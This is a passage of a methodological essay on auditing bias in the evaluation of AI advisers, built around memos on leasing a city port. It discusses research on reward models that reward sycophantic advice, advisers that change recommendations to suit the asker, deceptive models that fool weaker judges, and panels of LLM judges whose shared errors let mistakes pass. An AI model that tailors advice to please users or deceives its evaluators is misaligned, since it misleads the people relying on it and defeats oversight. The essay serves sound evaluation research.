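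A rubric for the port memos could cover sources, calculations and objections, with no item for recommending a lease. The raters' preference for leasing could still affect the scores through related items. For example, if most memos for leasing emphasise guaranteed income, a heavy weight on financial certainty would favour them.

### What the tests show about contested advice

Most of these results come from artificial cases. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the sycophantic answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the user's insight. A reward model can learn to penalize such phrases without learning to penalize an adviser that changes its recommendation to suit the user but writes in a sober tone.

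Both of the measures that Bharadwaj and colleagues use take human preferences as the standard, which is also doubtful for advice. People favoured the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models did so at a similar rate, but often disagreed with the human majority about individual pairs. Closer agreement would be an improvement only if the raters were unbiased, because a model that matches biased raters keeps their bias.

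Questions with known answers avoid that problem but measure something narrower. Fein and colleagues could tell when a reward model had abandoned the correct answer because they knew what it was. Their results show that an asker's opinion can outweigh correct information and that simple repairs may discard useful hints, but not how strongly the same models would reward a memo for matching a councillor's view on leasing. The rating task used by Gaebler and colleagues is closer to the port case because it compares a model's responses to two opinions about the same text and doesn't require a correct rating.

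### Rewarding disagreement

Developers can also overcorrect. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons, and the memo that matches the asker's view wins 80 of them. A developer adds 100 artificial comparisons in which the matching memo always loses. The matching memo now wins 80 out of 200, or 40%, so the reward favours disagreement. With β at 2, an adviser that originally wrote each memo equally often would recommend leasing to 31% of supporters and 69% of opponents. Adding 60 artificial comparisons would have cancelled the bias exactly, but the developer would have had to measure the bias first to know that.

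This adviser is no more independent than a sycophantic one, because its recommendation still depends on who asks. A councillor who noticed the pattern could get the memo he wanted by claiming to hold the opposite view. The adviser would also withhold the better memo from most of the people who were right to oppose leasing.

This adviser would score very well on a test that counts only how often a model gives in to wrong suggestions. The swing test detects the problem because the adviser's swing is −38 points instead of zero. The evaluator should therefore report the swing with its sign.

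## Handling beliefs that every evaluator shares

Balanced pools and regression adjustment both compare evaluators who hold different views, so neither can be used when every available evaluator holds the same belief, called a *shared prior*. For example, the port's councillors, consultants and automated judges might all favour leasing because they learned about ports from the same reports.

If every rater firmly favours leasing (s = 1), no regression can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of quality, because every row of this table fits their scores of 7.0 for memo F and 5.5 for memo G.

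| Agreement slope λ | True quality of F | True quality of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Reweighting the raters doesn't help, because they all give the same scores on average. Recruiting more of them makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, 100 raters put F at 7.0 give or take 0.2, and 10,000 put it at 7.0 give or take 0.02.

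If the raters all favour leasing but some only mildly, the evaluator can use a regression to compare mild supporters with firm ones and extend the line to a stance of zero, where he has no raters. The result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the tilt grows with the square of the stance, so that it is 0.25 points at s = 0.5 and 1 point at s = 1. Mild supporters then give both memos 6.25, and a straight line through the two groups puts F at 5.5 and G at 7.0 at a stance of zero. This gives G a lead of 1.5 points, three times its true size.

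Hiding the recommendation or swapping the two options' figures still helps when raters all think alike, because these methods change the memo and don't require raters who disagree. But they don't correct a shared belief about the facts. If every rater assumes that no neighbouring city will build a rival terminal, they will all accept a traffic forecast that depends on that assumption, whichever option the forecast favours.

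### How many independent judges a panel contains

Developers often hope to get a variety of views from a panel of language-model judges. What the panel adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If K judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 9 / 8.6, or about 1.05. However large the panel grows, its value never exceeds 1/ρ, so judges with a correlation of 0.4 can't be worth more than 2.5 independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the panel's average, which stops shrinking as members join. The formula is exact only if the judges' errors vary equally, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

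The least varied panel consists of one model sampled several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested such juries on 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The correlation between samples of the same model was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% as a jury of five. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

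In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, mixing families raises the most independent judges a panel can be worth from about 1.9 to 2.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied a panel of ten.

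| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, one Qwen3 model sampled five times | 5 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

A unanimous verdict from such a panel is weaker evidence than one from independent judges. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the method had access to the right answers. Shared errors can also distort comparisons between AI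 systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another until they accounted for the correlation between judges' errors.

These correlations probably understate the problem for the port. Researchers need an answer key to count errors, and Kohli's key was the label that most of 100 people chose, so a mistake that people and models share would count as correct. A panel with a low correlation can also share a prior. If every judge adds a point to memos that favour leasing, averaging cancels their unrelated mistakes but leaves that point in place.

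### Why another company's model may not help

Using judges from several developers may not provide different views, because their models can share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time. But the overlap was larger among more accurate models, including those from different companies with different designs.

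An adviser benefits when its judge makes the same mistakes, because the judge then marks them as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models judged other models' answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This result is a correlation, so it can't establish that similarity caused the higher marks. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

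Newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language-model judges with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities rather than text. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, while independent judges would be expected to repeat about half. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, which could explain part of this pattern.

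For the port, agreement between an adviser from one company and a judge from another is therefore weak evidence that leasing is better. The evaluator needs information from outside the panel, or a way to recognise when a minority of the panel is better informed.

### Bringing in the missing view

The most direct remedy is to recruit people who don't share the belief. The evaluator might look in a country where cities run their own ports, in a profession that rarely advises on leases, such as marine engineering, or among retired managers who ran terminals before leasing became common. Before hiring anyone, he should ask each candidate how likely they think leasing is to be better, because people from different backgrounds can still share a view, as consultants in five countries might if they had all read the same reports.

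A few outsiders can be enough to correct the scores. If ten firm opponents join 90 firm supporters, averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results again gives memo F 6.0 and memo G 6.5, as precisely as 36 evenly split raters would. This assumes that the outsiders differ only in their prior beliefs. A foreign port manager who doesn't know the city's labour law may score memo G badly because he can't follow its best section, and his low score would then be counted as a difference of opinion.

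If nobody suitable holds the opposing view, the evaluator can assign it to a person or a language model. The assigned opponent's objections are useful because someone can check each one. The scores are harder to use because they correct the bias only if the assigned opponent reacts as a real one would. Suppose the assigned opponent reacts half as strongly, giving F 5.5 and G 7.0. Averaging these scores with the supporters' puts both memos at 6.25, so G loses its lead.

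An assigned role changes some language models' judgments far more than others'. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small language-model judges six roles, including strict, lenient and safety-focused ones. The best judges' accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. However, the judges were checking answers against a key, and their roles were attitudes to marking rather than beliefs about the question. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues implanted in their debate judges had a far larger effect. The evaluator can measure the effect on his own judge by having it score mirrored memos in its assigned role. Even when a person or model plays a role convincingly, they can draw only on what they already know, so role-play won't reveal the rival terminal if nobody has heard of it.

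### Testing evaluators against known outcomes

An evaluator can also test how his panel treats a well-argued challenge to a consensus. He chooses old questions on which experts agreed and were wrong, such as when AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. For each question, he commissions one memo for the consensus and one against it, both using only information available at the time. He also includes questions on which the consensus was right, since otherwise a panel that always preferred the dissenting memo would get a perfect score.

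Suppose the panel prefers the consensus memo in 18 of 20 cases where the consensus was right and in 15 of 20 where it was wrong. The panel clearly leans towards accepted opinion, but some of those 15 choices may have been reasonable, because a consensus that later fails can have had the better evidence at the time. A better test uses cases in which documents from the period already contained the decisive objection. Someone outside the panel should choose these cases before the panel gives any verdicts.

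Later knowledge is hard to keep out, because people may recognise a famous case even without the names, and a language model may have read about the outcome in training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes/no questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Leading models appeared 35.8% better than smaller ones, but only 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's training data ended. Much of their apparent skill may therefore have been knowledge of the outcomes.

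For language-model judges, the evaluator should therefore turn off web search and use only cases settled after the judge's training ended. This leaves fewer cases, and most will concern short-term events. The test also assumes that a panel's behaviour on one subject predicts its behaviour on another. A panel that defers to failed consensuses on other subjects deserves less trust on leasing, but a panel that passes may still hold a false belief about ports.

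Evaluators can check some of a port memo's predictions within months, and the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of leasing. Suppose G gives an 80% chance that traffic will grow by at least 2% next year, and F gives 30%. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If traffic grows by 2.5%, G scores 0.04 and F scores 0.49.

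One forecast is little evidence of an adviser's accuracy, so the evaluator needs dozens, spread over many memos. He should set the questions himself, because an adviser that chose them could improve its record by predicting only easy things. But his choice of questions can still reflect the shared prior. If everyone believes that labour disputes don't matter to a port's income, nobody will ask the adviser to forecast strikes. Like the experts' past forecasts, a good record is only indirect evidence on whether leasing is better than public management.

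Settled forecasts can also help an evaluator combine several judges. Douven trained two methods on the models' forecasts, and both were more accurate than any single model or standard way of averaging. Kohli found much smaller gains from better aggregation, which suggests that this won't always work. Hossain and colleagues advise using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. Douven's language models remained substantially less accurate than the prediction markets.

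### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a few people on the panel know why the majority is wrong, but a majority vote discards what they know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and without an answer key nobody could have told which model to believe.

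Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recognise an informed minority. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore received more votes than the group predicted.

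Suppose 70% of raters favour leasing the port, but on average they predict that 85% will. Public management then gets 30% of the votes, more than the 15% they predicted, so the rule selects it.

A simple model shows why this might be right. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of raters would vote for leasing if it were better and 70% would vote for it even if it were worse. Each rater starts with a probability of 0.68 that leasing is better, sees one private piece of evidence, such as a contract from another city, and updates by Bayes' rule. The rater then votes for the option more likely to be better, and predicts leasing's share of the vote by averaging 95% and 70%, weighted by the updated probabilities that leasing is better or worse.

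| Rater's vote | Share of raters if leasing is worse | Rater's probability that leasing is better | Predicted vote for leasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing | 70% | 0.74 | 89% |
| Public management | 30% | 0.26 | 77% |

The average prediction is that about 85% will vote for leasing. If leasing is worse, the actual vote is 70%, and every prediction is higher because nobody can rule out that leasing is better. If leasing were better, the vote would be 95% and every prediction would be lower. A majority vote would choose leasing in both cases.

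Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information to use.

Voting can magnify a shared prior, as it did with the art prices. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that knowledge once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work belonged in the expensive half of the scale, but a majority vote of professionals got this right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

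Prelec and colleagues prove that, under their model, the rule chooses the best answer given the respondents' evidence. They suggest using it on claims that nobody can verify, including counterfactual questions about public policy, which would cover the port. Their experiments used only questions with known answers, so they don't show how well the rule works on unverifiable claims.

The rule also requires some raters to have evidence that bears on the truth and isn't already common knowledge, and raters must have a rough idea of how others would vote in each case. The sample must also be large enough. With 100 raters, a 70% vote has a margin of error of about nine points, so 85% is well outside it. With 20 raters the margin is 20 points, and the difference could be chance. Raters who can't predict the vote and guess 50% move the result only towards the majority's answer. A rater who wants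 public management to win could cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. To prevent this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.

When nobody has private knowledge of the truth, the rule's result is not evidence of it. Suppose all the raters formed their views from the same newspaper articles, and 70% would favour leasing whether or not it was better. They might still predict that 85% would favour it, because supporters of leasing are louder at council meetings. The figures are the same as before, so the rule again selects public management, but only because people misjudged one another's opinions. The evaluator can check for private knowledge by asking the minority what they know that others don't, and having someone verify their answer.

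The rule fails completely if every rater votes for leasing. Public management then gets no votes, so it can't be more popular than predicted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to language models, with the same limit. It replaces people's predictions with the probability that each model would give an answer, based on what the other models said. If the models always agree, the predicted vote equals the actual one, and no answer is more popular than predicted.

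### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is a related family of methods that scores an answer by how well it helps to predict what others will say. The idea is that someone who knows more about a question can also anticipate other people's answers to it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. An "expert" model, which can be much weaker than the others, estimates how likely a second adviser is to give the answer it gave, before and after reading the first adviser's answer. The first adviser's score is

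ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

averaged over many pairs of advisers and several experts.

Qiu and colleagues designed the method to catch deception. They report that ordinary language-model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Training on its scores also restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier training that made it deceptive.

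Their proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. They call this assumption unrealistic and show that a large, varied pool of advisers and experts can replace it. Either way, the guarantee covers only honesty, and an honest adviser can be wrong. Suppose the expert gives an 80% chance that a second adviser will recommend leasing, and raises this to 90% after reading the first adviser's memo for leasing. If the second adviser does recommend leasing, the first scores ln(0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 0.12, whether or not leasing is better. If the expert was already certain that every adviser would recommend leasing, each memo for leasing scores zero, whether it analyzes the port carefully or only repeats the common view.

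## Measuring the bias that remains

An evaluator who has balanced the pool, adjusted the scores or hidden the recommendation still has to check whether the correction worked. The *residual bias* is the part of the prior-agreement effect that remains after a correction. The evaluator can estimate it with an audit, in which new raters score memos prepared for the purpose. This kind of audit cannot detect a false belief about ports that every rater shares.

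### How much bias a ranking can tolerate

The lead that agreement gives memo F over memo G is the *false gap*:

false gap = 2 × λ × mean stance

As the first example showed, G keeps its true lead of 0.5 in the 80 to 20 pool only if λ is below about 0.42. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true lead, so he uses the smallest quality difference he wants the ranking to get right, here half a point.

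Suppose he has adjusted the scores using a single belief question with a reliability of 0.7, which leaves a λ of 0.3. The table shows what happens if he also recruits a new pool of 55 supporters and 45 opponents, with a mean stance of 0.1. The last column assumes that 100 raters score both memos, with random noise of one point in each score, and ignores any noise that the adjustment adds.

| Correction | Remaining λ | Mean stance | False gap | G's average lead | Chance that F ranks first |
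|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 | −0.70 | Nearly 100% |
| Adjustment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 16% |
| Balanced pool | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.1% |

A λ of 0.3 is below the threshold, but the wrong memo would still win about one evaluation in six. Keeping that chance below 2.5% requires G's average lead to be at least 0.277 points. In the lopsided pool, λ must then be below (0.5 − 0.277) / 1.2 ≈ 0.19, while in the balanced pool it can be as high as about 1.1.

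### Separating the adviser's fault from the raters'

The audit needs memos and raters that were not used to fit the correction. If the evaluator re-estimates the slope from the scores he used for the adjustment, he gets exactly zero, because the regression has already removed that slope. If he recruits new raters but measures their priors with the same single question, the estimate will still be close to zero even though the true λ is 0.3. This is because the adjustment removed all the tilt that can be detected with that question. The audit should measure priors with several new questions.

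The evaluator tests the adviser by having it write new memos for askers with opposite views and measuring how much its recommendations shift with the asker's view. He tests the raters with a fixed set of memos, crossing three features: the asker's view printed above the memo, the direction of the advice and the rater's prior. He can randomly assign the asker's view and the direction of the advice, but not the raters' priors. The table gives invented averages for memos with a true quality of 6.0.

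| Rater | Memo recommends | Asker favours leasing | Asker opposes leasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | Leasing | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Supporter | Not leasing | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Opponent | Leasing | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Opponent | Not leasing | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Memos that match the rater's own prior average 6.3 and the others 5.7, so λ is half the difference, or 0.3. Memos that match the asker's view average 6.1 and the others 5.9, which gives a slope of 0.1. If raters had scored only answers to their own questions, the evaluator would have seen only the combined slope of 0.4. With a remaining swing of 10 percentage points and an evenly split pool, tailoring would still earn the adviser 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 points.

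Measuring the faults separately also matters because they can cancel out. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy can reduce the error of a model that reacts too weakly to evidence. Correcting only the sycophancy could therefore make that model's answers worse.

Both halves of the audit have precedents. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models the same policy questions, varying only who was asking, and collected 30,990 responses. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) predicted individual ratings of Community Notes from whether a language model wrote the note, the rater's political leaning, and the interaction between them. It also included the square of the leaning to check whether raters at both extremes behave differently from moderates. A port evaluator can fit the same kind of regression with "corrected" and "uncorrected" in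 place of the two kinds of author. The interaction then measures how much the correction changed λ.

### Matched memos, planted flaws and a sham correction

The fixed set should include matched memos of equal quality with opposite conclusions, made, for example, by mirroring the income projections. Raters will find it harder to spot the altered version if the memos are about unfamiliar foreign ports. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes a similar set of 20 research findings that few people would know, half of them changed to contradict the real result. Using equal numbers of real and changed findings cancelled any general tendency to agree with statements. Each rater in the port audit should likewise see as many memos for leasing as against it.

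Half of the memos on each side should contain a planted error, because an audit that uses only sound memos can miss bias. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. The comments came in paired sets, and an article with a sound comment in one set had a fallacious comment in the other. Different groups saw different labels saying who had written the comments. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when labeled "written by human", while sound comments scored about the same under every label. These labels concerned authorship, not agreement, but agreement could also mainly affect ratings of faulty memos.

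The evaluator then compares how often raters find the planted errors:

detection gap = share found in unwelcome memos − share found in welcome memos

Suppose raters find 45% of the errors in unwelcome memos and 30% of those in welcome ones, with 200 chances to find an error in each group. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 24. Subtracting λ from the scores doesn't close this gap. The evaluator should also count the "errors" that raters report in sound memos, since a rater who objects to everything will find every planted error.

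Planted errors must be easy enough for raters to find some of them. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, Emerson and colleagues planted five errors in each version of their fabricated trial, and reviewers found 17% of them in the version that showed no difference and 8% in the version with a positive result. If the rates were much lower, even a strong bias would produce a small gap.

The audit also needs a *sham correction*, which resembles the real one but leaves out the part meant to reduce the bias. If the real correction hides the recommendation, the sham hides an equally long passage that doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose λ is 1.0 without correction, 0.9 with the sham and 0.3 with the real version. Hiding the recommendation then accounts for 0.6 points of the fall, and the other 0.1 may come from raters reading an edited memo more carefully. For a statistical adjustment, the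 evaluator can refit the regression after shuffling the stances among the raters. The slope should be close to zero, and if it is repeatedly far from zero, the procedure is finding a bias that doesn't exist.

### Testing for a slope small enough to ignore

Evaluators often test whether the remaining slope differs significantly from zero and treat a non-significant result as success. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner note in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. An evaluator could therefore appear to have removed the bias just by auditing fewer raters.

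Collecting more data can't prove that the slope is exactly zero either, because estimates always vary a little around the true value. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the usual solution to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 suggested testing whether a difference is smaller than the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. One checks whether the slope is above the lower limit of an acceptable range, and the other checks whether it is below the upper limit. At the 5% level, both tests are significant if the slope's entire 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

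The port evaluator sets the range at −0.19 to 0.19, the limit for the lopsided pool. The table compares two possible audits, assuming firm raters, independent scores and noise of one point.

| Scores collected | Estimated λ | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Small enough to ignore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 | No | 0.00 to 0.50 | Not shown |
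| 625 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes |

The usual test would approve the correction in the small audit and reject the one in the large audit, although only the large audit shows that the remaining bias is harmless. To have an 80% chance of showing that the bias is harmless, the evaluator needs about 240 scores if no slope remains and about 760 if the true slope is 0.1. He needs more if scores from the same rater or for the same memo are correlated, and the regression's intervals should account for that correlation.

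He has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost anything passes if the margin is wide enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of language-model designs, reports that five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. It also includes a design that was expected to differ, and the 90% interval for that difference ran from −0.041 to −0.025. That design failed at 0.03 but would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin in the paper. The sham correction can provide the same check in the port audit. If the sham also passes, the margin is too wide or the raters aren't responding to the memos at all.

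Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows three points on a 100-point scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for margins of five and seven points. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases its margin on how much a set of comparison models vary. This suits a search for unusual models, but a group of badly biased models could produce a wide margin. The port margin is based on the size of error that would change the ranking, which ties it directly to the decision. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) adds a useful preregistered safeguard: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

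### Rankings that change with the pool

A small slope can still reverse the order of two memos that are close in quality. The evaluator can measure this by computing each ranking twice, once for a pool with 80% supporters and once for a pool with 80% opponents, and reporting the share of memo pairs whose order changes.

With λ at 0.3, the false gap is 0.36 points in both pools, but in opposite directions. Two memos with opposite recommendations therefore rank in opposite orders in the two pools if their true qualities differ by less than 0.36. If the differences across many such pairs are spread evenly from −2 to 2 points, 18% of the pairs reverse. Before correction, with λ at 1, 60% would reverse.

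In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often crowdworkers and screened experts chose opposite winners when comparing the same pairs of AI answers. This happened in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous. The two groups still ranked the six AI models in the same order, because most of the differences averaged out.

The matching rankings were partly luck. Changing the group shifted the difference between two models' win rates by a typical 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). The chance that two neighbours in the ranking change places is then roughly

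Φ(−gap between them / 2.6)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. One pair of models was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would move, and with twenty it is almost certain. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent between models, and the groups differed in expertise, not in known priors. It still shows why an evaluator should report the gaps between advisers along with the number of reversals.

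Narrow gaps between models make a ranking fragile even if the pool stays the same. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 comparisons was enough to change the top-ranked model. After the researchers excluded the second-place model, changing the leader required removing 38 comparisons.

### The Martingale Score

The audit so far has measured scores. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a language model's beliefs respond properly to evidence and argument, without knowing the right answers. The test relies on the principle, mentioned earlier when discussing forecasts of AI risk, that someone with consistent beliefs can't expect to change them in a particular direction. Their prior should therefore not predict whether their belief will rise or fall.

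To test this, He and colleagues fit the line

change in belief = M × prior + constant

across many questions. M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, and a positive value means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which they call *belief entrenchment*. For example, if a model that starts at 0.80 ends at 0.83 on average, and at 0.17 when it starts at 0.20, M is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1.

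One study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate model estimated the belief expressed in each step. These estimates correlated well with those of two human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72), though each person checked no more than 20 problems.

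With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions, so entrenchment was strongest where answers are hardest to check. Debate reduced entrenchment overall. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, but He and colleagues could not show this for paper decisions. All three negative scores came from paper decisions with instructions to stick to the existing belief. Those instructions should have increased entrenchment, so M may not measure it equally well in every setting.

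Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, identify a flaw in the calculation. If a measured prior is too high by chance, the next measurement will usually be lower, which looks like a change of mind. For a perfectly rational agent, the expected score is then

M = −noise variance / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance)

In a simulation with such an agent, the score was −0.035. Correcting for the noise with the belief from one step earlier brought it to 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. Independent noise of this kind lowers the score, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

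With this correction, Akke and colleagues still found negative scores for five recent models that were choosing laboratory experiments. The models reacted too strongly to new results instead of sticking to their first beliefs. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by He and colleagues, which mainly looked at models reasoning without new evidence, while Akke's models received new data at every step.

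An evaluator can learn little about a rater's ratings from the Martingale Score, M. The rational rater described earlier, who used agreement as a clue to an adviser's quality, would have an M of zero and still give higher scores to memos that matched their beliefs. A rater with a positive M might score the reasoning fairly in both memos they agree with and memos they don't. An evaluator can use M to check whether a judge considers a memo before reaching a view, but not as a substitute for λ.

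The evaluator also cannot simply compare M from the balanced audit with zero. The rational rater with a prior of 0.80 moves to 0.90 after a memo for leasing and to 0.63 after one against it. He expects 62% of memos to favour leasing, and in that proportion his average change would be zero. In the audit he sees equal numbers of each, so his belief falls by about 0.03 on average, while that of a rater who starts at 0.20 rises by 0.03. M is then about −0.11, even though both raters follow Bayes' rule. The evaluator would need to compare M with this figure, or use memos for and against leasing in the proportions raters expect.

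### Varying the assumptions

Some raters will skip the belief questions, so the evaluator has to check how much the conclusion depends on the missing answers. Suppose 70 of 100 raters answer, their mean stance is 0.6, and λ is 0.3.

| Mean stance of the other 30 | Mean stance of the pool | False gap | Largest λ at which G stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
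| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Even if all 30 firmly support leasing, the false gap stays below half a point. But if the audit's interval for λ reached 0.40, the ranking would depend on the missing answers, and the evaluator should say so.

He can also ask how strongly an unmeasured belief would have to affect ratings to produce the result. Suppose raters who distrust official traffic forecasts favour memos against leasing. If this distrust has a mean of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, a slope of 0.14 would account for all of G's 0.14 lead after the adjustment alone. After both corrections the lead is 0.44, so the slope would have to be 0.44.

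### When a correction makes things worse

Adjusting for bias adds noise because the bias has to be estimated. If the evaluator estimates λ from a separate sample with a standard error of 0.3, the adjustment adds noise of 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 points to the gap between F and G. This is worthwhile when the true λ is 1 and the false gap is 1.20. When the true λ is only 0.1, the false gap is 0.12, and the adjustment introduces a typical error three times as large as the bias it removes. The adjustment reduces the expected squared error only if λ is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Balancing the pool first also helps, because a mean stance of 0.1 cuts the added noise to 0.06.

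A correction can also reverse the bias. If the evaluator subtracts a slope of 1.4 when the true one is 1.0, the remaining λ is −0.4 and the false gap in the 80 to 20 pool is 0.48 in favour of memos against leasing. A memo for leasing that is truly 0.4 points better would then lose. An evaluator who expected G to win might not notice this error, but the equivalence test would detect it because its margin applies in both directions.

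The same thing can happen when he combines corrections without measuring in between. Suppose hiding the recommendation reduces λ from 1.0 to 0.3, and he then subtracts the original slope of 1.0. λ is now −0.7, more than twice as far from zero as before the subtraction. He should re-estimate the slope after each correction and audit the final combination.

A change in the ranking doesn't show whether a correction helped. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that adjusting for language-model judges' preference for the first or second answer changed the top-ranked candidate on one benchmark. The adjustment could also change which judges a screening rule would exclude as insensitive. The researchers then compared the rankings with 1,689 human votes. For the port memos, human votes have the bias being tested, so the evaluator should instead compare the corrected and uncorrected scores on matched memos and planted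 errors, where he knows what an unbiased rater would do.
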